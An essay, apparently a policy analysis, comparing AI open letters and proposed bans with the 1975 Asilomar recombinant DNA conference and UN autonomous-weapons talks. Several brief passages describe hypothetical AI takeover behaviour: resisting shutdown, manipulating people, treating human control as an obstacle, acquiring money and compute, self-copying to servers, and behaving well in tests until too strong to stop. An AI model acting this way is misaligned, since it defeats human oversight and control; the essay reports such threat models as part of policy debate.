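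James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but changed his mind. He, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg voted against the conference's statement. The NIH still based its 1976 guidelines on the conference's approach and made them a condition of its funding, but privately funded laboratories did not have to follow them.

Yi recounts a breach that shows how exact the guidelines were. Early in 1977, researchers at Boyer's university copied the rat gene for insulin using a plasmid called pBR322, which the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The researcher doing the work had missed the difference. The team discovered the mistake on 4 February, kept working with the bacteria until early March, and eventually destroyed them. It later published an insulin experiment that it said had used a different, certified plasmid. Because the rule named particular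 plasmids, outsiders could compare the date of certification with the date the team finished the experiment. They grew suspicious when they saw that the NIH had certified the plasmid only three weeks before the team finished.

Exact rules were also easier to get around. The guidelines covered natural DNA, which might contain unknown and harmful genes. Boyer, who had just co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, avoided the restrictions by having chemists build an insulin gene artificially. This was arguably safer, since the chemists knew what was in the gene. A company can similarly avoid a compute threshold by training a model to just under it, but that model may be as dangerous as one just above it.

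The feared epidemics never came. Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were now widely thought to have been right. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, as biologists learned more about how genes work in bacteria. Because the 1974 committee had been specific about its concerns, later scientists could discover that it had been too worried and lift the restrictions.

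### What Asilomar left out

Critics have long complained that the organisers made the problem manageable by narrowing it. According to Yi, the biologist David Baltimore opened the conference by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, and they did not invite him. Green recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of only five nonscientists invited.

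Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay opposing Asilomar as a model for gene editing, adds that nobody at the meeting came from the developing world. It quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The meeting was hardly secret, since more than a tenth of the participants were journalists, but the journalists did not vote. The organisers of a 2025 anniversary meeting apparently accepted the criticism about representation. They brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*.

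The scientists had asked how to keep modified organisms inside the laboratory, but they did not consider what would happen when companies released them on purpose, as happened later with genetically modified crops. Issues in Science and Technology describes the long fight over those crops as the public's way of reopening questions that Asilomar had closed. In a January 2025 article in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, J. Benjamin Hurlbut similarly argued that scientists who govern themselves may win public acceptance for a while but breed distrust in the long run.

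Berg replied to such critics that gene therapy and modified crops were still far off in 1975, and that the conference's three days were barely enough to discuss the immediate hazards. His reply is reasonable for most of the missing subjects, but commercial use was already close. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt that both men had publicly supported. Berg knew about the application before the conference. According to Yi, who draws on the historian Matthew Cobb, Berg worried that publicity about the patent could derail the discussion of safety.

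The pause letter has the opposite fault. FLI raised wider social questions but, as Zvi complained, combined dangers that need very different remedies.

### January 2015: "pitfalls"

FLI's first AI letter followed its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories wrote that AI had great potential and that researchers should learn how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". They did not say in the letter what the pitfalls were. They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and did not ask anyone to stop doing anything.

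The detail was in an attached document on research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. It covered near-term problems such as unemployment, privacy, and who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. It divided the work for engineers into four parts: proving that a system meets its specification, making sure the specification is what people really want, protecting the system from attackers, and keeping the ability to correct it once it is running. It also covered more distant dangers, including a system that resists being switched off because it could not achieve its goal while off.

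The document led directly to the letter's request because it paired each problem with research that might solve it. The works cited in the pause letter's footnotes had no such link to FLI's 2023 request.

More than 8,000 people signed the January letter, including Musk, Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis, and the three researchers most closely associated with modern neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun has since become a prominent sceptic about existential risk from AI, and publicly refused to sign the pause letter. People with such different views could easily sign in 2015 because "pitfalls" could mean almost anything and few scientists object to more research.

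The request was also easy to meet. Within days Musk promised FLI his $10 million, and in July FLI announced about $7 million in grants for 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications. Recipients planned to study how machines could learn what people want by watching them, how AI systems could explain their decisions, and how to keep weapons under human control. Because FLI had found a donor, it did not need to persuade a government or a company, so the quick result is weak evidence of whether the mild wording worked.

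The headlines were more dramatic than the letter's mild wording. The BBC reported that experts had pledged to "rein in" AI research, when they had asked for more of it. CNET described them in its headline as protecting mankind from machines. Hawking had told the BBC a month earlier that AI could end the human race, and Musk had compared building it to summoning a demon. The letter gave reporters no specific danger to write about, so they probably used the ones its famous signatories had already described.

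The *AI FAQ* (2015), which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) posted that October, called the "alarmist media framing" hardly useful and said FLI's concern was very different from the one in films like *The Terminator*. FLI said it was unknown whether AI would turn out more like the internet, with large benefits and fairly small risks, or more like nuclear technology.

In the same FAQ, FLI explained losing control much more clearly than it would in the pause letter. It asked readers to imagine being told to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs. They could do so by closing every bridge from 5 to 10 in the morning, but that would defeat the purpose of reducing congestion. An AI system could make the same kind of mistake with more power. With only an internet connection, a system as intelligent as a human could make money on financial markets, hack computers, and pay or manipulate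 people to help it. It might also treat human attempts to control it as obstacles to its goal.

FLI therefore had a short, concrete explanation of the danger eight years before it asked "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The pause letter was about GPT-4's successors, so FLI could have used the traffic example and added that nobody knew whether those systems would have goals to pursue in the world. The explanation may have seemed a poor fit for GPT-4 itself, because it assumes that programmers give a system such a goal, as they would a trading program. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly to predict text, and Bubeck could not tell Russell whether it had developed goals of its own.

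### July 2015: a ban on a class of weapon

FLI published its second letter on 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. The letter defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. It gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description and kill them, and it excluded cruise missiles and drones for which a human pilot makes all the targeting decisions.

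The signatories then explained how the harm would happen. If one major military power developed these weapons, others would follow. The weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and would soon reach the black market. In its October FAQ, FLI repeated that buyers might use them to carry out assassinations, destabilise nations, subdue populations and kill members of a particular ethnic group.

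The autonomous weapons letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This wording is less exact than it looks, because an army can use the same drone to attack or defend, and "meaningful" could require a person to approve each shot or only to switch the weapon on. Still, it was specific enough for a diplomat to start from and a sceptic to argue with. Within days, Evan Ackerman argued in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, that the technology was too easy to build for any ban to work, and that engineers should make armed robots behave ethically instead.

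The letter contained a partial answer to Ackerman's objection. Its signatories pointed to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had broadly supported. Those treaties have not stopped every government or terrorist from acquiring such weapons, but they have made doing so harder and more shameful. The objection is stronger against a ban on small drones, because anyone can buy most of the parts in a shop.

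### Eleven years of talks

When the letter came out in 2015, diplomats had been discussing such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and has banned blinding lasers since the 1990s. The letter may have given these talks publicity and scientific support.

In 2016 the treaty's members set up a group of government experts, which first met in 2017. Progress was slow because the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In the FLI newsletter that announced the pause letter, Akhil reported that another session had just ended. He added that 33 Latin American and Caribbean states had called for legally binding rules at a meeting in Costa Rica, and that Spain, Portugal and Andorra had joined them. Some campaigners hoped these states would negotiate a treaty outside the UN process in Geneva.

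By the autumn of 2026, most governments wanted action on autonomous weapons. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Earlier that month, seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The convention adds binding rules through protocols. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chairs the relevant committee, suggested taking an extra year, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028, but he kept the word "protocol".

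The members met in Geneva in November and on the 21st agreed on less than either plan. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but decisions required consensus, so these states could not outvote the others.

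Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control", the phrase FLI had used in 2015. Thöni had a point, given what was possible, because replacing "protocol" with "instrument" allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one to approve the same text. But this strategic ambiguity, of the kind Eisenberg described, has only postponed the disagreement until the draft is finished.

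The American and Russian governments caused the delay because they did not want to be bound by a ban, not because the letter was vague. They understood well enough what a ban would cover. A more exact definition would help the experts who now have to write the rules, but it would not have changed those governments' interests.

### Who had to give something up

The biologists of 1974 had asked for a sacrifice they could make themselves. Berg thought the public trusted them because the warning came from the people doing the research, who had good reason to want to continue. They also settled the matter before a determined opposition could form. Berg doubted that the method would work for later controversies, which often involved economic self-interest and deeper conflicts over values.

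The researchers who signed the July 2015 letter could refuse to build weapons, but they could not stop armies from hiring others. Physicists had been in a similar position in 1945, as Akhil reminded FLI's subscribers in the week of the pause letter. In June and July 1945, several scientists from the American atomic bomb project warned that using the bomb on Japanese cities would lead to an arms race. They also suggested a specific alternative, setting one off on an uninhabited island, but the United States bombed two cities in August.

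The pause letter's request fell between these cases. Only a few companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so few people had to agree, as in 1974. But the companies' leaders had not written the letter, and most signers had no such training run to give up. The companies also had investors and competitors, which Berg's colleagues mostly did not yet have. With a more precise letter, OpenAI would have known which training runs to stop, but it would still have had to worry that Google would carry on.

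## The one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the pause letter, but two months later all three signed a much shorter warning about extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words now often called the extinction statement. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and then places this danger beside other "societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

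CAIS named an exact harm, extinction, which means that everybody is dead. FLI's phrase "loss of control of our civilization" is open to interpretation. But CAIS left out nearly everything else. It described no path from AI to extinction, did not specify which systems it meant, and asked nobody to do anything by any date. The closest it came to a request was "global priority", and a government could claim to have met that with a treaty, a research grant or a speech.

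### Pandemics and nuclear war

Governments already have budgets, agencies and treaties for pandemics and nuclear war, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wanted them to take AI as seriously. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS director Dan Hendrycks said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Countries had also cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he thought AI would require the same level of effort.

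The comparison is about priority, not likelihood. Someone could sign the statement while believing that AI was far less likely to kill everyone than a nuclear war was to break out, if they thought the finality of extinction made up for the difference. CAIS blurred this distinction by headlining its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which readers could easily take as a claim about how likely or how large the danger was.

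The two examples, pandemics and nuclear war, do not suggest how AI might cause extinction either. A pandemic can begin by accident, while a nuclear war usually requires somebody to give an order, and "from AI" could cover both accidental and deliberate disasters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two different dangers that the phrase could cover when he testified to senators that July. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he described threats from autonomous models as long-term. He spent his opening remarks on a nearer danger, that AI could help many more people misuse biology.

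### Why CAIS stopped at one sentence

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter, to draw a broader consensus. In a short preamble, CAIS wrote that people found it difficult to "voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks", and that it hoped to overcome this and "open up discussion". It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. Tallinn had used the same phrase about the pause letter in April, so the two organisations had much the same aim.

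*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) explains that CAIS kept the text short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. Hendrycks said the group had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that with a longer text "people might object to small details". Hendrycks, an organiser of the statement, was openly describing strategic ambiguity, which nobody at FLI has done for the pause letter.

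Hendrycks also planned how to collect the signatures. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalled sorting people by whether they would sign at once, only after two or three friends had signed, or only after seven had. He approached them in that order over about a month, and believed that emailing everyone at once would have failed completely.

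CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Sam Altman and Bill Gates, whose names pranksters had added to the pause letter, both signed the extinction statement.

### Who signed, and what it cost them

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day it was published. Some had also signed FLI's letter, but several of the best-known people signed only one of the two.

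| Name | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Signed | Did not sign |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Did not sign | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Scott Aaronson | Did not sign | Signed |
| Yann LeCun (Meta) | Did not sign | Did not sign |

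Aaronson had asked the pause letter's signatories why they wanted six months and how they would know when to resume. Neither question applies to the May statement, which did not propose a pause. CAIS also attracted signatories from outside computing, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that he hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

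The writer Daniel Jeffries, a sceptic, explained the executives' signatures in a tweet quoted in InformationWeek's *Tech Leaders Endorse AI 'Extinction' Bombshell Statement*: "Looks good. Costs nothing." Meyer thought the lack of detail must have attracted Altman and Amodei, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

This is probably right for the companies in May 2023. In the Senate two weeks earlier, Altman had criticised the idea of a pause, and the statement did not require OpenAI to cancel a training run or delay a product.

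Signing still put some people's reputations at risk, however. If it had brought only good publicity, Hendrycks would not have needed a month of careful approaches, and nobody would have waited for seven friends to sign. He told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. The risk fell as the list grew, which explains why the order of signing mattered.

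Meta's absence also counts against the idea that any AI company would happily sign. LeCun, who led its AI research, did not believe in the danger. Meta's leaders also had a commercial reason not to sign, because the company released models for anyone to download and alarm about AI could lead to restrictions on that.

The two lists of signatories cannot show exactly how much the statement's lack of a request mattered. By the end of May, Hinton had left Google and Altman had testified to the Senate. CAIS had also spent a month approaching people personally, while FLI had written its letter in a hurry. Still, it is hard to imagine any amount of persuasion getting the three company heads to sign a promise to stop.

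### Whether extinction deserved priority

The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter, disputed the statement almost phrase by phrase on the day CAIS published it, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They called "risk from AI" ambiguous but thought it implied a machine acting on its own. They expected that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much sooner.

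They also argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. A pandemic was still under way, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change, which CAIS had not mentioned, had very likely begun. They then asked what the signatories really believed about AI:

- If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.
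- If the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could predict, harms that were already happening should come first. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories held this view.

This leaves out a middle position. Someone who expects dangerous systems in five or ten years has no need to switch off today's models, but has good reason to start on laws and treaties that take that long to agree. Hendrycks made this point in his remark about COVID-19. Rapid AI progress since 2023 has also made it harder to assume that the danger depends on some unforeseeable discovery, although rapid progress alone does not show that AI would kill anyone.

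Lazar and colleagues had a stronger case against the executives, who were building more powerful models as fast as they could. Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why anyone would release and keep improving a technology that caused them such grave fears. Amodei partly answered this in July, when he told senators he would not have founded Anthropic if he did not believe AI's benefits could outweigh its risks. That is a reason to build AI, but it does not explain why the companies were building it so quickly.

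The "rogue human" argument addresses only one reading of the statement. If a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, many people would call that extinction from AI. CAIS could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding a few words about how AI might cause extinction, but each scenario it added might have reduced the number of signatures.

Critics also feared that talk of extinction would distract from present harms. In its press release, CAIS called it "crucial" to address those harms, and Hendrycks wanted governments to deal with both present harms and the risk of extinction.

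### Influence over regulation

Lazar and colleagues also wrote that the greatest dangers of technology had usually come from people who used it to gather wealth and power, and that industry leaders were proposing rules that would entrench their own. A rich company, for example, can obtain a licence to train large models more easily than a small competitor can.

An editorial in *Nature*, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages investment and an international race, and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, said letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

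Both charges can be true if companies welcome rules on hypothetical future models and resist rules on the products they sell. But support for licensing is poor evidence of a commercial motive. On the day CAIS published the statement, the Future of Life Institute, which had no models to sell, also called for licences. It wanted developers to pass an audit before large training runs and to prove their systems safe before release, as drug companies must. It repeated its call for a pause, which no company had requested.

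Events in the Senate support Kak more than the fear about licences. In July 2023 Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and Russell, all of whom had signed the statement. None of the statement's prominent critics testified with them. The senators were still critical of the companies. Blumenthal called the safety promises that seven companies had just made at the White House "unspecific and unenforceable". Josh Hawley said the true nightmare was AI in the hands of two or three corporations, and entered into the record a newspaper article about the toll on workers who clean up ChatGPT. The companies were able to make their case, but Congress never passed the licensing law that critics thought would entrench them.

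### What politicians did with the statement

Two European leaders quoted all 22 words of the statement that autumn. On 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) read it to the European Parliament in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, describing it as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that summarises climate science for governments. In the same part of the speech, she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models.

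On 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) also quoted the statement in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He called loss of control the most unlikely but extreme case, and told the public not to lose sleep over it. But he said leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers" warned of such risks. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, and said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

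Sunak's reasoning shows that the company heads' signatures mattered because a prime minister can dismiss a worried academic more easily than the people who build the systems. But as Lazar and colleagues noted, his government had brought up extinction before CAIS published the statement, so the statement is better seen as support for a policy he was already developing. Because CAIS had requested no action, both leaders could quote the statement in full and then help companies train more models without contradicting it.

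The statement is harder to trace in the US Congress. At the July hearing, Blumenthal said that many people besides his three witnesses had mentioned human extinction. He was probably referring to the statement, but he did not name it. In November, senators invited experts to a session with "Doomsday Scenarios" in its title (Bourgon, 2023, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). The statement may have helped make such a title respectable, as may other events that year.

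Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree, signed the statement. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) describes how he and a colleague, Sara Jacobs, added a provision to a defence bill that would require a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Lieu had thus identified one way the general danger could arise and proposed a remedy for it. But he had sponsored a similar bill in April 2023, a month before CAIS published the statement.

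Legislators turned to more specific warnings when they wanted to regulate the models themselves. In December 2024 five U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would have set up an office to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations before their release. To justify it, they cited warnings from defence, intelligence and energy officials about biological, chemical, cyber, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did not cite the extinction statement. A reviewer can test whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent, but to test for extinction risk they would first have to decide how extinction might happen.

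In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. Their outline of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". A forum summary, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, adds that the bill cites the pause letter, which had asked for a halt to training rather than construction. Executives' warnings may therefore harm their companies after all, if politicians use them to justify limits the companies did not choose.

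### Agreeing on the problem first

Hendrycks defended the lack of remedies by saying he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies. John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, similarly said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that such warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and start working out how to manage them.

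People can sometimes agree on a solution before they agree that a problem exists, though establishing the problem first is sensible. The biologists of 1974 stopped their experiments while they still disagreed about the danger. Many early signatories of the pause letter wanted AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction. Waiting for agreement on the problem also has a disadvantage, because people who already have a proposal are better placed to use Kingdon's policy windows.

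Some signatories later wrote detailed proposals. In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Krueger and 21 others released a paper that *Science* published in revised form on 20 May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". They described how an AI system with an unwanted goal might gain people's trust, acquire money and computing power, influence decision-makers and copy itself to servers around the world. They also discussed the risk that criminals or governments would deliberately use AI to do harm.

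Their requests were equally specific. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They asked governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities, and to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), Russell called theirs a consensus paper that demanded strict regulation instead of "voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". He complained that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies.

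Krueger proposed the one-sentence statement to win broad agreement, and a few months later he helped write a paper that spent several pages on how AI could cause harm and what could be done about it. This sequence supports Hendrycks's view that a warning can come first and the details later. But 25 people wrote the paper, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among them. This is weak evidence that they rejected its proposals, since scientists do not usually circulate a research paper for signatures.

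## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and the bill that had to define it

On 22 October 2025 FLI published its next major warning, the superintelligence statement, which at 30 words was even shorter than the pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Eleven months later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence development, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. They had to define superintelligence, which FLI had mostly left undefined.

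### What the signatories agreed to

In a short preamble above the statement, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that leading AI companies aimed to build superintelligence in the coming decade, which it described as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It listed the concerns this had raised, including that people might become economically obsolete and lose power, freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, that national security might suffer, and that humanity might even die out. FLI wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people opposed a rush to superintelligence, the aim Tallinn had described in 2023.

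Akhil reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total passed 130,000 in 2026. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, alongside Hinton. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. The extinction statement had required nothing of their companies, whereas FLI now wanted to prohibit superintelligence, which OpenAI had publicly made its goal.

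| | Pause letter (2023) | Superintelligence statement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Four questions about propaganda, jobs, replacement and loss of control | None in the statement; a list in the preamble, from lost jobs to extinction |
| Path | An "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can control | None |
| Scope | Training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Superintelligence, which did not exist in 2025 |
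| Request | All labs stop for at least six months, or governments make them | A prohibition until both conditions are met; no one named to impose it |

The 2025 statement's scope suited FLI's largest fears better. In 2023, FLI had asked about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, but the pause it requested covered any system more powerful than GPT-4, a chatbot model. A ban on superintelligence targets the kind of system that might replace humanity. It also left every existing product on sale, so someone who used ChatGPT daily could sign without wanting to give it up.

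But the statement names only what might be lost and the technology to blame, so readers had to work out for themselves how that technology would cause the loss.

### From six months to no end date

The Future of Life Institute complained in its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies were pursuing superintelligence "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". That objection would support another pause just as much as a prohibition.

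Events since 2023 probably explain the change. By late 2025 the labs had trained many models more powerful than GPT-4, so the old threshold was useless. Tallinn had also said that the drafters chose a six-month pause because the labs would have no excuse for refusing it. The labs refused anyway, so FLI had little reason to keep its request small. The companies had also become more open about their aim, which let FLI oppose a goal they had announced themselves. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence, and that summer Meta put the word in the name of a new division.

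*Keep the Future Human*, an essay that FLI's director, Aguirre, published in March 2025, made a much more detailed proposal. It argued for "closing the gates" to AI that surpasses people in autonomy, generality and intelligence together, and suggested legal caps on computing power and strict liability for developers. None of this is in the statement. FLI had also left its best explanations out of the pause letter, but haste can hardly be the reason this time, because the statement came seven months after the essay. FLI more likely wanted broad support. Bannon and Prince Harry could both oppose machines that replace people, but they probably would not have agreed on a chip regulation.

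### Conditions without a test

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected on social media that the statement was too vague for governments to turn into policy. Each of its three main terms is vague enough to partly support his objection.

"Superintelligence" is the hardest term to apply, because FLI's description is of a finished system. Once a system exists, one could test whether it outperforms all humans at nearly everything. But FLI wanted to forbid development, so someone would have to predict whether a system would be superintelligent before it was built. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models but could not foresee some of its abilities. A lab acting in good faith might not know whether a planned training run would produce a prohibited system.

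The phrase "broad scientific consensus" does not specify what share of scientists must agree or which scientists count. The biologists at Asilomar reached such a consensus in 1975 despite a few prominent dissenters, but they had a list of participants and a text to vote on. AI researchers are divided between people like LeCun, who do not believe in the danger, and people like Yudkowsky, who expect that making superintelligence safe will take decades. Whether they reached a consensus would therefore depend largely on whose views were counted.

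The phrase "strong public buy-in" does not specify which public. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, FLI's own polling found that 64 per cent agreed with its position and 5 per cent backed the status quo. This is some evidence that buy-in was missing in 2025, but it does not settle how much support would be enough to lift the ban, or whether Americans could give that support on behalf of everyone else.

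Stuart Russell, who signed, instead described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers thought it might cause extinction. This moves the burden of proof to the developers, as drug laws do. A drug regulator does not have to predict every way a new medicine could hurt people, because the company must first show that the medicine is safe enough. The comparison supports FLI's position, but a drug company also knows which office to apply to and what sort of trial to run, and the proposal specifies neither.

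FLI's stated aim is the better defence, because a petition can show that many people oppose something without including a test for identifying it. Zvi made a similar argument about the pause letter. The defence fails once somebody tries to enforce the text, because enforcement requires such a test.

### Forbidding particular uses and behaviours

A month before FLI's statement, another group of campaigners had tried to avoid the problem. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user should cross, and to enforce them.

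The organisers suggested limits in an accompanying explanation. Some concerned uses, such as giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons or using AI for mass surveillance. Others concerned behaviour, and would rule out systems that copy themselves without human permission or that their operators cannot shut down.

Inspectors could check for most of the red lines without deciding how intelligent a system is. They can ask who authorises a launch, and testers can try to switch a model off. ARC's 2023 test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself was an early version of such a check. Unlike FLI's prohibition, the red lines also allow a very capable system that crosses none of them. Somebody who fears superintelligence itself would consider that a gap, since a system might behave well in every test until it was too strong to stop.

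The Red Lines call was less exact than its examples, because its signatories did not commit to any particular line and left governments to choose. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026. The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that clear examples alone would not have produced one.

### The definition changes in three weeks

Sanders first used FLI's superintelligence statement in the findings of a bill, where its wording did not matter much. A March 2026 draft of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes both the statement and the pause letter in its findings, which explain why a law is needed but do not make anything illegal. The part of the bill with legal force concerns the construction of buildings, which is much easier to define than superintelligence.

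The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was harder to draft. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and Sanders and Casar introduced it on 23 September. TIME's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators in Britain were also seeking a ban.

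The two sponsors gave two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. The first compares a system with people. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the September summary by Sanders and Casar, said this could include "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The comparison with people changed between the announcement and the bill, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described two days after its introduction.

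| Text | How well the system must do | Compared with | On how many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's preamble, October 2025 | Significantly outperform | All humans | Essentially all |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Match or exceed | Human performance | A broad range |
| Bill, as Stan describes it | Exceed | Human performance | Most |

The summary and FLI's description cover very different systems. In 2023 GPT-4 did well on many exams designed for people. If "human performance" means the average person's, a prosecutor could have argued that GPT-4 already matched it across a broad range of tasks, and so was a superintelligence under the summary. It would not have been one under FLI's description. The bill's definition is narrower than the summary's, but whether a system meets it still depends on whether the system is compared with an average adult, a trained professional or the best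 in the world, and on how one counts tasks.

The sponsors defined their temporary pause more exactly, so a lab could at least work out whether it applied. According to Stan, it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. It would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. GPT-4 is above the 10^25 threshold by most estimates, so this pause would extend to less powerful systems than the one FLI proposed in 2023.

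### One trait and one company's models

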